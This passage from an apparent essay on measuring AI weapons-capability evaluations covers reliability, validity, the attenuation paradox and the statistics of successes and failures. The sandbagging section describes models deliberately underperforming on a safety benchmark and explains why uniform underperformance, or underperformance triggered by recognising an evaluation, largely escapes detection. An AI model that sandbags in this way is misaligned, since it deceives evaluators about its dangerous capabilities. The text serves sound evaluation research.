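| True-score variance | 100 | 200 |
| Random error variance | 50 | 50 |
| Reliability | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with the capability | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The leak makes the test more reliable and less valid. An evaluator who saw only the reliability would think that the test had improved.

Contamination makes models look too capable, but false reassurance is more likely to come from scores that are too low. Scores may be too low because the prompts or tools are poor (weak elicitation) or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

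Deliberate underperformance is hardest to notice when it affects every question equally. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, researchers had models alter their behaviour on a safety benchmark, then looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This check caught at least 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions, but 35% of runs in which it did so on all of them. A uniform change mostly looked like an ordinary model with a different level of ability. The check also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models.

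The benchmark rewarded refusals, so the altered models appeared to have higher ability. On a test of weapons knowledge, uniform underperformance would presumably look like lower ability, but the researchers did not test this. Comparing each model with a record of its earlier ability caught 84% of the uniform changes, but for a new model the evaluator may have no record from before the underperformance began. The researchers had instructed their models to behave differently, and they warn that a model scheming on its own initiative might be harder to catch.

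To find systematic error, the evaluator has to change the part of the procedure that might be causing it. If a model scores 85% on published questions and 65% on new ones of the same difficulty, contamination is a plausible explanation. If a second team with different tools gets much better results from the same model, the first team's elicitation was weak. These changes can't reveal an error that is present under all of them. For example, a model that underperformed whenever it recognised an evaluation would do so with new questions and new tools as well.

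### The attenuation paradox

Up to a point, removing random error from a test makes it more valid. In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described tests that become less valid as their reliability rises, and called this the attenuation paradox. She objected that the most basic concept in test theory should not behave this way, but concluded that "Reliability is paradoxical". *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the idea to work in the 1940s, including an analysis by Ledyard Tucker.

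Tucker considered a test whose questions were all equally difficult. If each question were perfectly reliable, anyone who could answer one could answer all of them, and everyone would get either full marks or zero. The test would give the same result every time but could only divide people into two groups. An invented 40-question test, built on assumptions like Tucker's, illustrates this. In this example, ability follows a normal distribution and the average person gets half the questions right.

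| How strongly each question depends on ability (0 to 1) | Reliability (KR-20) | Correlation between score and ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At first, better questions raise both reliability and validity. Beyond a reliability of about 0.95, the questions become so alike that they all divide people into the same two groups, and the score no longer distinguishes people within each group. If the questions varied in difficulty, a perfectly reliable test would still produce a range of scores. Agent benchmarks can be very reliable for ranking fixed systems, but they usually mix easy and hard tasks, which gives them some protection from this problem.

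Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real achievement and aptitude tests. He also objected to measuring it with an ordinary correlation, which captures only straight-line relationships. With a measure that allowed for curves, the paradox still appeared but over a smaller range. Lord thought the basic question about a test was how well it discriminates when someone has to make a specified decision about a specified examinee. By that standard, the test in the bottom row is excellent for one purpose. It correlates with ability at only 0.80, but it identifies without error everyone above its single level of difficulty. If that level matched the threshold for a dangerous capability, the test would be nearly ideal for detecting that capability.

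A more common version of the problem, which Cronbach and Meehl warned about, arises when test designers choose questions that agree with one another. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, used the diagnoses of 242 patients and their answers to ten questions about depression. They selected five questions to maximize alpha and five to best predict the diagnosis. The first set had an alpha of 0.80 and correlated with the diagnosis at 0.33. The second had an alpha of only 0.63 but a correlation of 0.40, as high as that of the full 20-question version. Only one question appeared in both sets. The second set included the question with the weakest correlation with the diagnosis, apparently because it added information that the others did not.

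A formula shows how much this agreement can cost. If a test has K tasks with equal variances, which each correlate at c with the outcome and at r with one another, then:

correlation of the total score with the outcome = c × √K / √(1 + (K − 1) × r)

Under the same conditions, alpha is K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r). A higher r raises alpha but lowers the correlation with the outcome. Suppose an evaluator has to choose between a narrow set of multiple-choice questions, which resemble one another closely, and a varied set of agent tasks:

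| Test | Tasks | c | r | Alpha | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow multiple-choice set | 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Varied agent tasks | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Varied agent tasks | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The agent tasks predict the outcome better, even though there are half as many. The comparison assumes that each agent task is as closely related to the outcome as each question is. An agent task might be less closely related, since one unlucky choice early in a long task can spoil the rest. But the 20 agent tasks would still predict the outcome better unless c fell below about 0.13.

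Weapons evaluators cannot select tasks as Smits and colleagues did, because they have no equivalent of the diagnosis. They have to rely on experts' judgement of what an attacker would need. This avoids the danger, which Smits and colleagues acknowledge, of choosing questions that predict the outcome only through a coincidence in the data. But an unusual task would lower alpha whether it adds something useful or is irrelevant, and relying on judgement means that nobody can check which is the case.

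The results on depression do not break the reliability ceiling, because alpha underestimates the reliability of tests with varied questions. According to Smits and colleagues, a test with a reliability of 0.8 can have an alpha of zero. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) emphasise in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that classical test theory does not require all the questions to measure the same thing. In their view, the value of a total score ultimately depends on how well it predicts events that matter.

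An evaluator can instead estimate the reliability of a varied test from repeated runs, although the estimate applies only to the tasks in the test. Another option is to build a battery, a set of separate tests that are each consistent but correlate weakly with one another. For example, one test might cover planning and another troubleshooting. Smits and colleagues consider batteries expensive and slow to develop, but in a weapons evaluation a battery would let readers see which abilities a model had and which it lacked.

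Evaluators who publish alpha alone encourage people to prefer narrow tests. Psychologists have had this problem for years. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* cites a systematic review that found that researchers often reported no evidence of their scales' quality except alpha.

### The standard error for one model

Lord's emphasis on a specified examinee suits weapons-capability claims, because most of them are about one model and, as Moss's objection implied, the ceiling cannot settle such a claim. A more useful figure is the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in that model's score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, its standard error is approximately:

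standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 60% on 40 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, or ±15 points, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Reducing the margin to ±5 points would require about 370 questions.

This calculation uses no other model's scores. Classical test theory also gives a typical standard error for a group, which is the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the earlier example with 40 questions, this was 7.5 points for the varied models and 7.9 points for the frontier models, so range restriction hardly affected how precisely the test measured each model.

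Whether ±15 points is precise enough depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a score of 60% on 40 questions is good evidence that the model's true score is below it, because a model with a true score of 80% would get 60% or less only about 0.3% of the time. If the threshold is 70%, a model exactly at the threshold would get 60% or less about 12% of the time, so the same result leaves real doubt about whether the true score is below the threshold. Readers can do this calculation themselves if the company publishes the score, the number of questions and the threshold, even if it tests no other models.

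The margin also depends on what the claim covers. The ±15-point margin applies to a claim about all the questions the evaluator could have asked. For a claim about these 40 alone, only chance differences between runs count as error. If they cause 40% of the error variance, as in the earlier example, the margin shrinks to about ±10 points. Neither margin includes systematic error. If poor tools lowered the model's score by 20 points, the interval from 45% to 75% would be centred on the wrong figure, and adding questions would narrow the interval without correcting its centre.

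### Verified successes and failures

If a model completes a difficult task once and experts confirm the result, the model can do that task, whatever its average on other tasks. Someone who wants to show that the model is dangerous might therefore argue that they don't need a margin of error, and for that task they would be right.

But the verification has to be sound. Suppose a model fails all 40 tasks in a test, and an automated grader wrongly accepts 5% of failures. The chance that the grader accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. So if only software graded the attempts, and it accepted just one out of many, that success is weak evidence and an expert should check it.

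A genuine success may also be rare. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Low rates can still matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. At a rate of 1%, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But the attacker would have to recognise the few good answers among hundreds of bad ones, as the experts did for the evaluator. A novice might be unable to do this without testing each answer in a laboratory.

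Success on every trial shows that a model can do the task, but not that it can help someone make a weapon. If a project has ten steps and a person using the model has an independent 90% chance of completing each, they would finish the project about 35% of the time. The evaluator's version of a step may also be easier than the real one, and the model's success adds little uplift if a textbook contains the same answer. One success can still matter a great deal if the task is the step where people usually get stuck, but the evaluator needs evidence that people do get stuck there, which a transcript of the model's answer cannot provide.

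Showing that a model cannot do a task takes far more evidence than showing that it can, because the evaluator has to rule out successes that have not happened yet. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, which is roughly 3/n for large n.

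| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

After 40 straight failures, a success rate of 7% is still possible, and an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. To show that the attacker's chance is at most about 10%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 straight failures, or 30 for each attempt the attacker might make. This is practical for short questions that software can grade, but would be very expensive for agent tasks that run for hours or answers that experts have to read.

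The calculation also assumes that the evaluator's attempts are as good as the attacker's. If 3,000 attempts all use the same unsuitable prompt, they show only that this prompt does not work. Fewer attempts by several independent teams could be better evidence, because each team might find an approach the others missed. The formula does not measure how much better. If a company publishes a model's weights, attackers can also train the model further, and failures by the original version are then only weak evidence about what the altered one could do.
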